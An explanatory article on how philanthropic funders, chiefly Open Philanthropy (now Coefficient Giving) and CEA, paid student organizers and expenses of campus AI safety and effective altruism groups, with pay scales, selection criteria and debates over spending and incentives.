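# Paid student organizers and philanthropic funding of campus AI safety groups

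## What campus AI safety groups do and who pays for them

A campus AI safety group is a student-run university club that teaches and discusses risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and helps its members find work on them. An organizer is the person, usually a student, who runs the group. Undergraduates are seldom paid to run clubs in other fields, as Open Philanthropy (2024) acknowledged when it reviewed its own practice. Since about 2021, however, philanthropic funders have covered AI safety groups' costs, and until the winter of 2024–25 they also paid undergraduates to organize the groups. The main funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

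Below, "stipend" means money paid for an organizer's time. "Group expenses" means money for food, books, rooms, events, retreats and similar costs, excluding pay for anyone's time.

A Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023 reported AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, nearly all of them started in the previous year and a half. Their subject has widened since. The Pathfinder Fellowship, a current funding programme, invites groups on technical safety research, AI policy, AI security and the welfare of AI systems in its call for applicants, *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*. It asks that organizers know enough to explain the main AI risks to a beginner.

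### A group's year

Groups recruit at the start of the academic year. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative invited students to an interest meeting with dinner on 26 August 2026, and took applications until 6 September for introductory courses in AI safety and AI policy. Groups tend to call these courses "fellowships", but they are weekly discussion groups in which a handful of students and a facilitator work through set readings. Many use material from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The format has a precedent in the introductory course on effective altruism (a movement described below), which had been used successfully to start about 50 student clubs, according to *AI Safety University Groups*, an early guide for organizers.

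In late 2022, organizers of the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, two neighbouring groups, described how they had adapted Ngo's course. They expanded it from seven weekly meetings of 90 minutes to ten of two hours, provided food, and had everyone do the reading during the meeting. They found that students understood the material much better and had better discussions, possibly because nobody was rushing to finish the reading beforehand. More than 230 people applied that autumn and about 130 enrolled, in 13 sections; about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, and several spent most of their working time on the groups.

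The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative published similar figures for 2025–26, which it called an outlier year. It received 244 applications in the autumn and accepted about 80 people, then accepted 89 of 115 applicants in the spring. About half of those who began a technical course finished it, compared with 85% for the policy course. The group also held eight talks, with a median in-person audience of about 45 in the spring, and ran a reading group for graduate students that averaged eight people. It sent members to Washington to learn about policy work and to a research conference in Berkeley. Its student research projects did less well. Organizers expected two of the six to produce something publishable, and blamed a lack of time.

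A new group is smaller. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that about 50 people took part in programmes at the University of British Columbia during the group's first academic year, and that three socials each drew 30 to 50 or more.

Many groups also hold retreats, where students spend a weekend or so away with invited professionals. The Harvard and MIT groups ran two in the autumn of 2022 for a total of 85 people, with guests from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and from Open Philanthropy. Several participants said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in the field. Campus groups openly aim to steer students into such careers. The Georgia Tech organizers advise other groups to concentrate on a few promising members and meet them one to one, because they believe blog posts and lectures alone will not move a student off a default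 career path. They measure their success partly by placements, and count more than 15 since their previous report.

### Why a distant donor pays for a student club

Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, wrote in August 2022 that money for work on the long-term future was abundant but few people were motivated to do that work. The case for funding campus groups starts from this claim. If they were right, an extra dollar does the most good when it brings in another capable person.

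In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal compares spending some time on AI safety research yourself with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. Persuading the friend adds a whole career of work in return for a few weeks or months of yours. She notes that the argument depends on how good your own research would have been and on whether people as able as you can be persuaded. A student club looks like an efficient way to persuade people, since most of its members have not settled on a career.

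Open Philanthropy has tested the second premise by surveying people in the field about how they got there. In a 2020 survey of roughly 200 people doing or considering longtermist work, the median age at first contact with effective altruism or related ideas was 20. In a second survey in 2023, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) listed a university group, unprompted, among the four main influences on their career, more than named any other single influence.

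*Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose's summary of the 2020 results, explains that Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers already thought promising, so the answers were mainly success stories. A student who came to two meetings and disliked them would not be in the sample. Most of the groups that respondents credited were also probably effective altruism groups, since few AI safety groups existed before 2022. The surveys suggest that many people enter the field at university, but they are much weaker evidence of how many would have entered anyway.

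The scarcity claim is also only partly true now. Money is still plentiful, and in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing about hiring in the field, reports a strong supply of junior researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships that year, and many of those programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The field was short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, experienced managers, grantmakers and generalists. Members of an undergraduate club would need years to become ready for most of those posts, though the review identifies student organizers as natural candidates for one kind of generalist job, running programmes that bring others into the field.

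### From effective altruism clubs to AI safety clubs

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. In its early years it was best known for urging graduates to take high-paying jobs and give the money to causes such as mosquito nets against malaria. Many members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, partly by preventing human extinction, is a moral priority. Advanced AI then became one of their main concerns, and EA student clubs became a place where undergraduates first heard about it.

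Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI safety group, was interested in animal welfare when he joined the university's EA club. He was later persuaded by the argument about AI and announced a separate group in summer 2022. When he advertised its first seminar to Stanford students that September, he did not mention EA or longtermism. The Harvard and MIT organizers likewise promoted their courses by presenting the problem as technically interesting first and morally important second, and they thought this had worked.

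Funders encouraged the separation from EA groups. Zabel argued in the 2022 post that plenty of people would want to prevent human extinction, "no fancy philosophy needed", and that a club devoted to AI could reach students whom an EA club would not. She also argued that a well-paid organizer looks odd in an EA group because the group implicitly claims to put money to its best use. High pay would seem less odd in an AI safety group, she wrote, because people associate such groups with the technology industry, where high pay is unsurprising.

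AI safety and EA groups nevertheless continued to share people and, for some years, a source of funding. Many early figures and complaints about paid student organizers concern EA groups, or both kinds together, so they may not apply to AI safety groups.

### The funders and the organizations between

Most of the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Good Ventures, the foundation they started, supplies most of the funds for the grants that Open Philanthropy researches and recommends. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion across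 all causes.

The other names that recur are these:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports EA groups with mentorship, money for expenses and organizer retreats. It funded campus organizers before mid-2022, when Open Philanthropy took over much of that role, and it took back the funding of EA groups at the end of 2024.
- The EA Infrastructure Fund makes grants to projects that build the EA movement. It once funded many university groups, until EAIF stopped most of that work and pointed applicants to Open Philanthropy.
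- The FTX Future Fund was the longtermist grantmaker of Sam Bankman-Fried, and ended when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed in November 2022.
- Kairos is an AI safety nonprofit that took over Open Philanthropy's funding of most AI safety student groups in July 2025.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) acts as a fiscal sponsor, meaning an established legal entity that holds and spends money on behalf of a project that has no legal form of its own.

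### What the money buys

Stipends are the contentious item. A funder estimates how many hours an organizer will work and pays the organizer for them. Everyday group expenses are smaller. On its 2025 programme page, Open Philanthropy gave event food and supplies, promotional materials and venue rental as examples, and said groups commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy also counts offices and retreats as group expenses. A lease commits the funder to paying rent whether or not students use the office. The Harvard organizers thought their office was worth having because they held nearly all their meetings there and newcomers could meet experienced members. They attributed part of the MIT group's poor retention to its lack of an office. Georgia Tech's group got a dedicated conference room for free after its organizers met with professors.

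Retreats and workshops add travel, lodging and meal costs, and they are often run by organizations other than student groups. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended $441,000 for the Global Challenges Project to hold student workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology. Such workshops lasted three days, with students' expenses paid. Campus groups may supply many of the participants, but this kind of funding doesn't appear in their budgets, so adding up grants to the groups understates what donors spend on reaching students.

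### How money reaches a student

Open Philanthropy usually gave grants directly to individual organizers. By its own figures, it made about $5.9 million in such grants between 2022 and April 2024, across EA, AI safety and other groups combined. Recipients were neither employees nor contractors, and they generally received the stipend as a lump sum.

That arrangement left students to handle their own tax. Penn State tells its own fellowship holders what commonly applies in the United States, which is that a stipend may be taxable income, the payer withholds nothing, and the recipient must file and pay. Some funders don't send a tax form. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which has no connection with AI safety, tells American grantees that it won't send one and that they may still owe tax. A 20-year-old receiving a first large payment could easily spend money owed in tax. In at least one case, Open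 Philanthropy covered the tax on a payment by adding $4,050 to the $10,000 it gave full-time American organizers for health insurance.

Most oversight happened before payment. Applicants described their plans and past experience, and some had an interview. They also agreed, on an Open Philanthropy form, to read CEA's guidance on members' wellbeing if they received funding. Bergal and Zabel wrote that their programme would not offer mentorship or other hands-on help. Zabel acknowledged that a group's results are hard to measure and that her team had limited capacity for vetting.

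When a funder gives a grant to a nonprofit, the people managing the money are closer to the students than the funder is. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support* reports that in November 2023 the funder recommended £318,410 (then about $405,000) for Arcadia Impact to support EA and AI safety groups in London. The nonprofit keeps the accounts and answers to the funder for the whole sum, and its staff can see whether a group is meeting. Students owe tax on what the charity pays them for their time, but not on what it spends on rooms and food for their club. Effing Foundation's *Do I have to pay taxes on grant funds I receive?*, advice from another unrelated American grantmaker, similarly distinguishes a grant to a charity or fiscal sponsor from a payment to a person for work.

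The newest way to fund a group's expenses is through a card with a spending cap. Under the arrangement in Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025), BERI gives this card to the organizer of a group that has no legal entity of its own. Open Philanthropy had paid expense money into organizers' bank accounts, so students had to keep it separate from their own money and might have to explain it at tax time. With a card, the money never becomes the student's, the sponsor can track the spending, and the cap limits what a careless or dishonest organizer can lose. The card does not provide a way to pay people for their time. When Kairos launched the programme, it had not decided how to pay the graduate students who could still receive stipends, but said that BERI might hire them as contractors or employees.

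## Abundant money and the first objections, 2021 to mid-2022

### Paying organizers while money was scarce

Volunteers ran almost all EA groups until 2018, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began to offer Community Building Grants. In the first round, CEA made 22 offers worth $623,000 (CEA 2018). Nearly all were for organizers to work full-time or part-time on a city, national or university EA group.

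Some years before the money became abundant, CEA's staff had considered how grants might distort the thinking of the people who received them. They planned to judge each grant mainly by members' careers. In the first year they would count members who reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas, and in later years those who went to work in such areas. They worried that organizers might push members towards jobs that didn't suit them, or might come to believe that career changes mattered most and stop questioning the metric even when they had evidence against it. CEA hoped to limit the damage by giving credit afterwards for other good results, but admitted that this might not be enough.

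In October 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) expected to make only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants before the end of the year, partly because it had raised less than it hoped. In August 2020 it stopped taking most new applications while it improved the programme. When the programme reopened in 2021, CEA limited its university grants to "focus universities", which included Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and the University of Hong Kong. It chose them mainly for their records of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. Organizers elsewhere could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

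The CEA Groups Team (2021), in *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, reported that 13 of the 17 focus universities had at least one funded organizer, up from six the year before. Most of these students worked part-time. CEA had approved 24 grants totaling 7.4 full-time jobs, so the average recipient had funding for just under a third of a working week. Four people at Columbia shared funding for three-quarters of a full-time job, while one person at Cambridge had a full-time grant. CEA had also paid potential organizers to spend eight weeks of the summer learning how to build a group. A CEA staff member added that any of the groups could use at least two full-time people.

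Open Philanthropy was meanwhile funding student education at Stanford through the university. In December 2019 it recommended $250,000 for Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The grant was to expand their work with student research and a speaker series, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University*. In January 2021 it recommended a further $1.5 million over two years. The plans now included student fellowships and career development, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Claire Zabel investigated both grants for Open Philanthropy. The grants covered global catastrophic risks in general, and academics directed the work. The public descriptions give no breakdown, so the students' share is unknown.

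### What the pledges changed

By the spring of 2022 Moskovitz, Tuna and Bankman-Fried had each pledged billions of dollars. Estimates put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $24 billion, and his FTX Future Fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. George Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, described how the money had changed habits. He recalled that a few years earlier, people at EA meet-ups had all felt uncomfortable eating in fancy restaurants because the money could have gone to an effective charity. Now, he wrote, EA groups paid for weekly restaurant dinners to get students talking, and organizers heard that an all-expenses-paid retreat was among the most useful things they could run.

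The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also expanded its plans in late 2021, replacing its university grants with jobs. Campus Specialists would work for CEA for at least two years, with a starting salary in the United States of $66,900 to $80,000 for someone with no work experience. They would also get £2,000 for coaching and training, and could spend 30% of their hours on other projects. Students could take paid internships, part-time during their studies or full-time in a vacation. CEA hoped that by 2024 at least a dozen leading universities would each have a "campus centre", an EA hub with an office and full-time staff. It hoped each would help at least eight people a year begin careers on the world's most important problems. A centre might, for example, run an AI safety bootcamp or a course for future development economists.

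CEA offered job security partly because its earlier one-year grants had hurt some recipients, who felt they could lose both their income and a meaningful career if they failed to meet unclear standards. CEA also wanted the role to carry more prestige and better rewards.

According to the launch post, applicants who founded a centre could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years. When a reader asked what the money would buy, a programme staff member suggested large retreats, student workspace, prestigious fellowships and salaries for a team of ten. One group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year, and the staff member was fairly confident that CEA would find $3 million for a campus in 2025 if a specialist had a good use for it.

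A calculation in the launch post helps explain this confidence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had roughly estimated that a person in one of the most valuable roles creates millions of dollars of value a year. CEA assumed $2 million a year over a 40-year career and discounted future value by 20% a year, which puts most of the total in the first decade. It thought the best specialists might help create about ten such people a year, and put the present value of ten at around $80 million. CEA acknowledged that some of the ten would have entered such careers anyway, and expected that adjusting for this would reduce the total several-fold.

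Even if the estimate was a hundred times too high, the remaining $800,000 would cover an $80,000 salary ten times over. Almost any plausible campus expense looks worthwhile by this kind of calculation, so it does little to help an organizer tell good expenses from bad ones. The calculation also depends on a guess about what one person's work is worth.

Students also heard this argument as advice on how to spend their own time. The launch post quoted a memo by Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund. If a student could do the work, didn't hate it, and attended a suitable university whose group was short of staff, he guessed there was an 80% chance that the best use of their undergraduate years would include at least a full year's worth of organizing. Shlegeris would also be the fund's main assessor of applications from groups outside CEA's list.

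### Rosenfeld's two objections

Rosenfeld published his post on 12 April 2022. He thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile and the new money was very good news overall. The money could also open organizing to students who couldn't afford to do it unpaid. His objections were about side effects that a calculation about a single retreat would leave out.

The first objection was that the spending looked wasteful and self-serving. Rosenfeld said he now had to answer complaints about spending more often than the usual objections to EA, such as whether anyone can really compare charities. People asked him whether his transatlantic flight to a conference was a good use of charitable money, or whether sending privileged students to a rented house for a weekend was the most effective use of a donor's money. Some of these critics were committed members, and one was a sympathetic student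 who might otherwise have become more involved. If people who care about waste stay away, a group ends up with a larger share of people who don't. Rosenfeld added that one careless funder could produce a bad headline for everybody.

He also thought newcomers were confused. EA had drawn many people in with the claim that a few thousand dollars could save a life. Those people now heard that the movement had more money than it could spend well, while malaria was still killing children.

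The second objection was that funding might make students less likely to question EA's ideas. Being involved in EA used to mean giving up money and some social standing, so those who stayed had probably thought hard and been convinced. Rosenfeld asked readers to imagine a first-year student in 2022 who reads a free book and becomes curious. The student learns that EA organizations will pay for time spent building a longtermist group, cover flights to conferences around the world and supply whatever else the group needs. No other student society could offer as good a deal. Rosenfeld thought the student was unlikely to look hard for faults in longtermism or to leave because of doubts.

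As evidence, he cited psychological research on motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for whatever suits us. He also wrote that several organizers had told him they were not convinced of longtermism but followed the money anyway, and that he had overheard people, possibly joking, talk about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip.

These anecdotes support his argument about self-deception less than they seem to. An organizer who takes a stipend and admits to doubts has let the money change what he does, but not what he believes. That is a problem for a funder who wants sincere organizers, and perhaps for the students they teach, but it is not self-deception. A student whose beliefs had changed because of the money would probably not know it and would report being convinced, so conversations with organizers cannot show how common self-deception is.

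Rosenfeld thought the danger was greater for longtermism than for other parts of EA, because it had the most money, the most complicated philosophy, and projects that gave the least feedback about whether they were working. An error could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. He conceded that careful grantmakers might protect the movement by funding only sound work, but then everyone would depend on the judgement of a few people, and recipients might be slow to criticize them. He was writing about EA groups, but a paid organizer of an AI safety group has a similar reason not to ask whether the risks are as large as the curriculum suggests.

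He suggested modest remedies without much confidence in them. Groups could publish rough estimates of the costs and benefits of their retreats and offices. Funders could make clear that a grant did not depend on agreeing with them. Organizers could book cheaper hotels and earlier flights, and remember that $5,000 spent on a speculative project might have saved a life elsewhere. None of these would remove the incentive he had described, since the stipend and travel would still go to students who stayed involved.

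### Whether frugality was worth keeping

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the next day that he had had the opposite reaction. When he first encountered EA, its reluctance to spend on retreats, student groups and pay bothered him, because the benefits seemed to outweigh the costs quite strongly. He took the reluctance as some evidence that people were acting the way they thought an altruist should, without working out what would do the most good. More spending would have made him more convinced that they were serious. He had no firm view on which reaction was more common.

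Others gave reasons to think Hubinger was not unusual. Ryan Carey pointed out that a frugal movement attracts frugal people, so its members will underestimate how many outsiders feel differently. Ben West said that more of his job candidates asked why the pay was not far above the market rate than asked why it was so high. But job candidates are a poor sample, because a student put off by the spending would be unlikely to apply.

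Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained the disagreement by arguing that frugality had been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, because living cheaply and giving money away is much easier for somebody who cares about the cause. Once a group offers free dinners and travel, attendance is only weak evidence that someone cares. Todd did not entirely regret this, because frugality had also led groups to refuse useful expenses, such as a larger table at a student fair. It had made some members feel guilty to the point of burning out and had kept out people with low incomes or dependants.

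Todd thought that the movement needed new signals, and suggested focusing intensely on the top priority, showing enthusiasm for working out how to do good, being willing to try unconventional projects that might fail, and giving away at least 10% of one's income. Only the last has an obvious cost, since a student who wants a stipend can easily show enthusiasm and can propose an ambitious project at the donor's expense. Todd acknowledged that it was difficult to find signals that were both hard to fake and easy to explain.

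Hubinger and Todd were mostly answering the objection that the spending looked bad. If they were right, generous spending would attract some serious people and repel others, and a movement could reasonably accept that tradeoff. Neither showed that a paid student would examine longtermism as carefully as an unpaid one.

### People who come for the money

Rosenfeld's imagined student is sincere but reasons badly. Other people in the movement worried more about insincere students who would learn the right words to get grants and free trips.

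They argued that opportunists would do more harm than just wasting the money they took, because someone who wants money or influence gains from hiding poor results and pushing out colleagues who might notice. Honest people would find this unpleasant and leave, so the share of opportunists would grow. Sceptics replied that funders turned down many applicants, and that anyone who wanted a second grant would eventually have to show results. Having to show results is a weaker check on student groups than on most projects, because it may take years to see whether a member's career has changed.

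One commenter on Rosenfeld's post proposed testing job applicants for altruism and having outsiders review organizations' results. Another thought vague warnings about bad actors could themselves damage trust. A third said that organizing had become comfortable and carried status, and that he trusted the typical new organizer less than the earlier ones, who had often given up income or security to do the work. The director of EA Germany disagreed, saying the job was still hard and paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere. These were all impressions, and nobody offered a count of people who had joined for the money.

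### "Show us your numbers"

On 18 April, Jack Lewars (2022), in *FTX/CEA*, asked the two organizations to publish the rough calculations behind their recent grants and campus spending, or to say plainly that there were none. At EA Global, the movement's main conference, he had just heard a mixture of anxiety and scorn about money. Several students had told him the same about their own groups and asked him not to name them for fear of repercussions. One claimed that they had told CEA their group needed no money, but that CEA gave them $5,000 anyway and told them to spend it on dinners. Lewars called this hearsay and invited CEA to correct it.

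Jessica McCurdy, who worked on CEA's support for university groups, replied the same day. She wrote that CEA had not sent money to any group that hadn't asked for it, although a staff member might well have encouraged a group to ask for more. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a student who said the group needed nothing, and then heard from the funder that it should think bigger, could fairly describe the result as money that nobody wanted.

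McCurdy said that CEA made too many small grants to publish a calculation for each, but explained CEA's general reasoning. Companies such as Facebook, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs spent about $1 million a year at each university where they recruited. CEA thought that attracting a student to an EA career was worth at least as much as McKinsey spent, though CEA spent significantly less.

Readers questioned most of this. One looked for figures on corporate recruitment and found little beyond an American average of $6,110 per graduate hired in 2018. Another objected to McCurdy's remark that the companies' work was probably neutral for the world at best, and she agreed that she had put it too strongly. Lucas Lewit-Mendes asked why McKinsey was the right comparison, since a donor's alternative was to fund something else, such as a global health charity. Nathan Barnard replied that the companies'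 budgets suggest that campus recruitment works, and that EA groups compete with them for the same students. That is a reason to think money can attract students, but, as Barnard recognized, it doesn't show whether one more recruit is worth more than the malaria nets the same money would buy.

According to budgets that emerged in the discussion, CEA planned to spend $5.4 million on groups of all kinds in 2022, about a tenth of the $50 million a year that Lewars had thought it might be approaching. In a comment, CEA put support for university groups at about $1.5 million across some 75 campuses, an average of $20,000 each, which was a fiftieth of what McCurdy said the companies spent. By then CEA was handing its programme for leading universities to Open Philanthropy, so the average probably leaves out much of what the best-funded groups later received.

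Readers also tried the calculation that Lewars had asked for. One reasoned that if $5,000 of dinners has a 2% chance of changing one career, each changed career costs $250,000. If CEA deserves only a third of the credit, and the organizer and the student the rest, the cost is $750,000, which he still thought a bargain at a top university. Another reader estimated that a dinner made a student about 1% more likely to take up a high-impact career, and a subsidized flight 5%. Lewars welcomed the attempt but suspected that those percentages were too high by orders of magnitude. The case for the spending depended on these small probabilities, and everyone in the exchange was guessing at them. McCurdy said that CEA had a fair amount of evidence that dinners helped groups, but she did not present it.

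### Why CEA withdrew

Lewars had missed the announcement that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had closed the Campus Specialist programme and the internships in April 2022, about half a year after launching the programme. The head of CEA's groups team said the decision was about focus and denied that CEA had lost faith in paying organizers at leading universities. The team had been trying to serve those universities, newer student groups, and city and national groups simultaneously, and each needed different help.

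By its own account, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did better with the other university groups. Its accelerator programme gave new groups training, mentors and funding, and users rated it 9.1 out of 10. The programme was also growing, and *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 update* lists 30 groups and more than 60 organizers in the spring of 2022. At the focus universities, demand for basic services had more than tripled in a year, and the team hired people simply to keep up. Weekly management calls by video had proved less useful to specialists than CEA expected. The team also feared that CEA's presence was discouraging other organizations from trying their own ideas, and considered Open Philanthropy better placed to fund ambitious groups.

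The case drew partly on a survey from January 2022. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 13 kinds of support from CEA and eight from other people and organizations. Support from CEA averaged 4.2, compared with 5.1 for the other support.

CEA did not report how many people answered, but there cannot have been many. According to its records, the three universities together had the equivalent of 6.8 full-time organizers in mid-November, including part-timers. Their groups were also among the best staffed in the movement, so their needs probably differed from those of new groups. CEA noted that it had divided its own services into finer categories than other people's, which may have lowered its average, and that it had designed some of its retreats for less experienced students. A second survey, of organizers from earlier-stage groups who attended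 a CEA event that January, found a narrower gap, 4.8 against 5.4. CEA scored lower in both surveys, but a difference of less than one point among a few selected respondents is weak evidence that its support was worse.

The full-time organizers found several forms of funding quite useful. CEA referred those who wanted more to Open Philanthropy, whose new University Organizer Fellowship was open to students at any university.

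## Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship of 2022: pay, selection and reasons

Unlike CEA, Open Philanthropy did not limit its University Organizer Fellowship to a list of universities, and people who were not students could also apply. Their groups could focus on EA, longtermism, AI safety, forecasting or rationality (how to reason and decide well). Bergal and Zabel wanted to see more clubs outside EA, partly because there were so few that they would learn from funding some, and they said they were excited about the new Harvard AI Safety Team. They also kept funding EA groups, including those mainly concerned with present-day problems.

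### What organizers could earn

Open Philanthropy first set pay as an annual amount for full-time work, reduced in proportion for people who worked fewer hours. It offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year and other American organizers $60,000 to $95,000. Later it quoted part-time organizers an hourly rate instead. The table compares the two scales. Its middle column divides each annual amount by 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year. Open Philanthropy did not publish the figures in that column.

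| Organizer | First scale, full-time per year | First scale, per hour | Later part-time rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US undergraduate | $45,000–$80,000 | $22.50–$40 | $21–$27 |
| Other US organizer | $60,000–$95,000 | $30–$47.50 | $25–$32 |
| UK undergraduate | £31,800–£47,800 | £15.90–£23.90 | £15–£19 |
| Other UK organizer | £35,800–£55,900 | £17.90–£27.95 | £18–£23 |

Hardly any undergraduate could have earned the $80,000 that newspapers reported in 2023. Bergal, answering questions on the EA Forum as abergal, explained in August 2022 that the annual figures were for full-time work. She did not expect undergraduates to organize for 40 hours a week, and most grants so far had been for 15 hours or less. She agreed that the programme page had not made this clear enough.

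An undergraduate who organizes for ten hours a week over 30 weeks works 300 hours, or 15% of a 2,000-hour year. On the first American scale, that student would receive between $6,750 and $12,000, or between $10,125 and $18,000 for 15 hours a week. At the later hourly rates, the student would earn $6,300 to $8,100 for the same 300 hours, so the bottom of the undergraduate range fell only slightly while the top fell by about a third.

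At first, an organizer's place in the pay range depended on the city's cost of living, the role, the person's track record and the university. Open Philanthropy later dropped the university from its list of factors. By then it had also stopped distinguishing undergraduates from other full-time organizers. Full-time pay in the United States then started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year. Work that needed technical expertise, in AI for example, could raise pay by up to 25%. Full-time organizers in Britain started at £4,000 to £5,000 a month.

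Full-time organizers in the United States also received $14,050 a year for health insurance, including the allowance for tax. The fellowship funded group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year, in addition to any stipend. Organizers could apply for expenses alone. A group's leader could request stipends for helpers who worked less than ten hours a week, so the helpers didn't have to apply separately.

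Organizers could spend up to 10% of their paid time learning about their group's subject, so a student with a 300-hour grant could spend 30 paid hours reading machine learning papers. They weren't paid to study introductory material. Open Philanthropy also didn't pay for work already done, so a volunteer who had built a group over the past year could get money only for the year ahead.

The minimum commitment was ten hours over a semester. Bergal thought that anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester should strongly consider applying, even if they would have done the same work unpaid. She believed that funding generally leads people to do better work. She also thought that paying organizers shows other students that funders value organizing and that it doesn't demand great sacrifices, which might encourage them to try it. If an organizer would have volunteered anyway, the stipend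 buys only any improvement in their work and any encouragement to others.

### Whom the funder chose

Bergal gave the most weight to four qualities in her decisions. An organizer should be truth-seeking and open-minded, should understand the group's subject well or know where their understanding is weak, and should care about the group. They should also have enough social skill that people don't find them highly off-putting, which she described as a much lower bar than being outgoing. She also valued conscientiousness, friendliness, ambition, taking ideas seriously, good judgement about what the group should do, and being sharp in conversation, but gave these less weight.

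Bergal deliberately ranked ambition low. She thought an energetic organizer with a poor grasp of the material could do more harm than a lazy one, by misrepresenting important ideas to more people and putting off some of the most promising. When a reader asked whether she would prefer organizers to become more ambitious or more truth-seeking, she chose the latter and said it wasn't close. She thought a recent push in the EA movement had already made people ambitious enough. For the same reasons, she preferred groups with a small core of members who discuss the subject in depth to groups focused on attracting more people, though she still wanted groups to spend substantial time on outreach at the start of the year.

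On paper, this partly answers Rosenfeld's complaint that money would discourage students from questioning EA's ideas, since the funder was asking for people who question things. Open-mindedness is much harder to select for in practice, because applicants who want the stipend have a reason to seem open-minded, and the person judging them usually holds the views that an open-minded applicant might come to reject. Rosenfeld also worried about how the money would affect students' judgement after they received it, which an application form cannot test.

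Five staff members evaluated applications at the time: Bergal, Zabel, Eli Rose, Bastian Stern and Kasey Shibayama. One of them took the lead on each application, and Bergal said they often relied heavily on references and on advisers at Open Philanthropy or organizations close to it. Applicants who passed a first screen might have to answer further questions in writing or on video. Organizing experience helped, but Bergal said it was generally not the main factor.

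She relaxed the first two criteria in some cases, such as when a group's other leaders were strong and wanted the applicant on board, or when the organizer worked mostly behind the scenes and seldom dealt with students. She was also more lenient towards groups that were geographically or culturally far from any EA centre. Fewer people there would have come across the ideas, so simply making them known was worth more, and a better organizer was less likely to come along in the next few years. A weak organizer there would also have less influence on the movement's culture.

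By August 2022, Bergal and Zabel had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly for the programme, or 60%. That rate is higher than at most paid fellowships, but it does not by itself show how strict the selection was, because students who already run a club are an unusual group. Many had probably heard about the fellowship from people who thought they would suit it.

### The Century Fellowship

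Zabel wanted organizing to become an attractive career. She described the work as demanding because a 20-year-old has to learn difficult subjects well enough to discuss them with very bright peers, mentor and manage those peers, run large events and handle personal conflicts, usually without a manager of their own. People who can do all this have other options with more prestige and security. Zabel argued that the funder should pay them fairly, and that longer-term support would persuade more good organizers to stay.

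Open Philanthropy created a second, much more generous programme partly for this purpose. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, the programme gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years. It also provided $10,000 a year for personal development, the same $14,050 for health insurance in the United States, and travel to conferences. Fellows who supported student groups automatically received another $100,000 a year for group expenses. One American organizer could therefore cost $224,050 a year before travel. Fellows starting an organization could also request money to employ the equivalent of up to five full-time collaborators.

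The fellowship was full-time, so few undergraduates could take part. It was also open to people who were not organizers. In August 2022 Bergal said that Open Philanthropy had funded a mixture of people, some of whom she found hard to categorize. She also said that the bar was much higher than for a grant to a specific project. Evaluators mainly judged the person and expected plans to change. Fellows could switch projects freely, and those who lost interest in the programme's goals could leave with three more months of funding.

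The selection criteria were career stage, commitment to work on the long-term future, aptitude and ambition. Bergal placed ambition among the secondary qualities for ordinary organizers, but it was a main requirement for the people who would receive the most money. That may be reasonable in a programme meant to produce founders, but some of them would be running student groups, and their budgets would make it easier to spread any misunderstanding of the subject.

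Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications on 14 September 2023. Coefficient Giving attributes the closure mainly to the programme's design rather than to changes in the funding landscape. Staff had concluded that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, almost always made more sense than giving a promising person two years of money and letting them decide what to do with it.

### What the programme cost

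The organizer fellowship reached far more places than the Century Fellowship and cost less per group. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows $5,873,322 up to April 2024. With repeated names removed, the published list has about 110 universities and cities, from Harvard and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe and the Hanoi University of Science and Technology. The average was a little over $50,000 per place over more than two years, while a single Century Fellow running a student group could cost four times that in one year.

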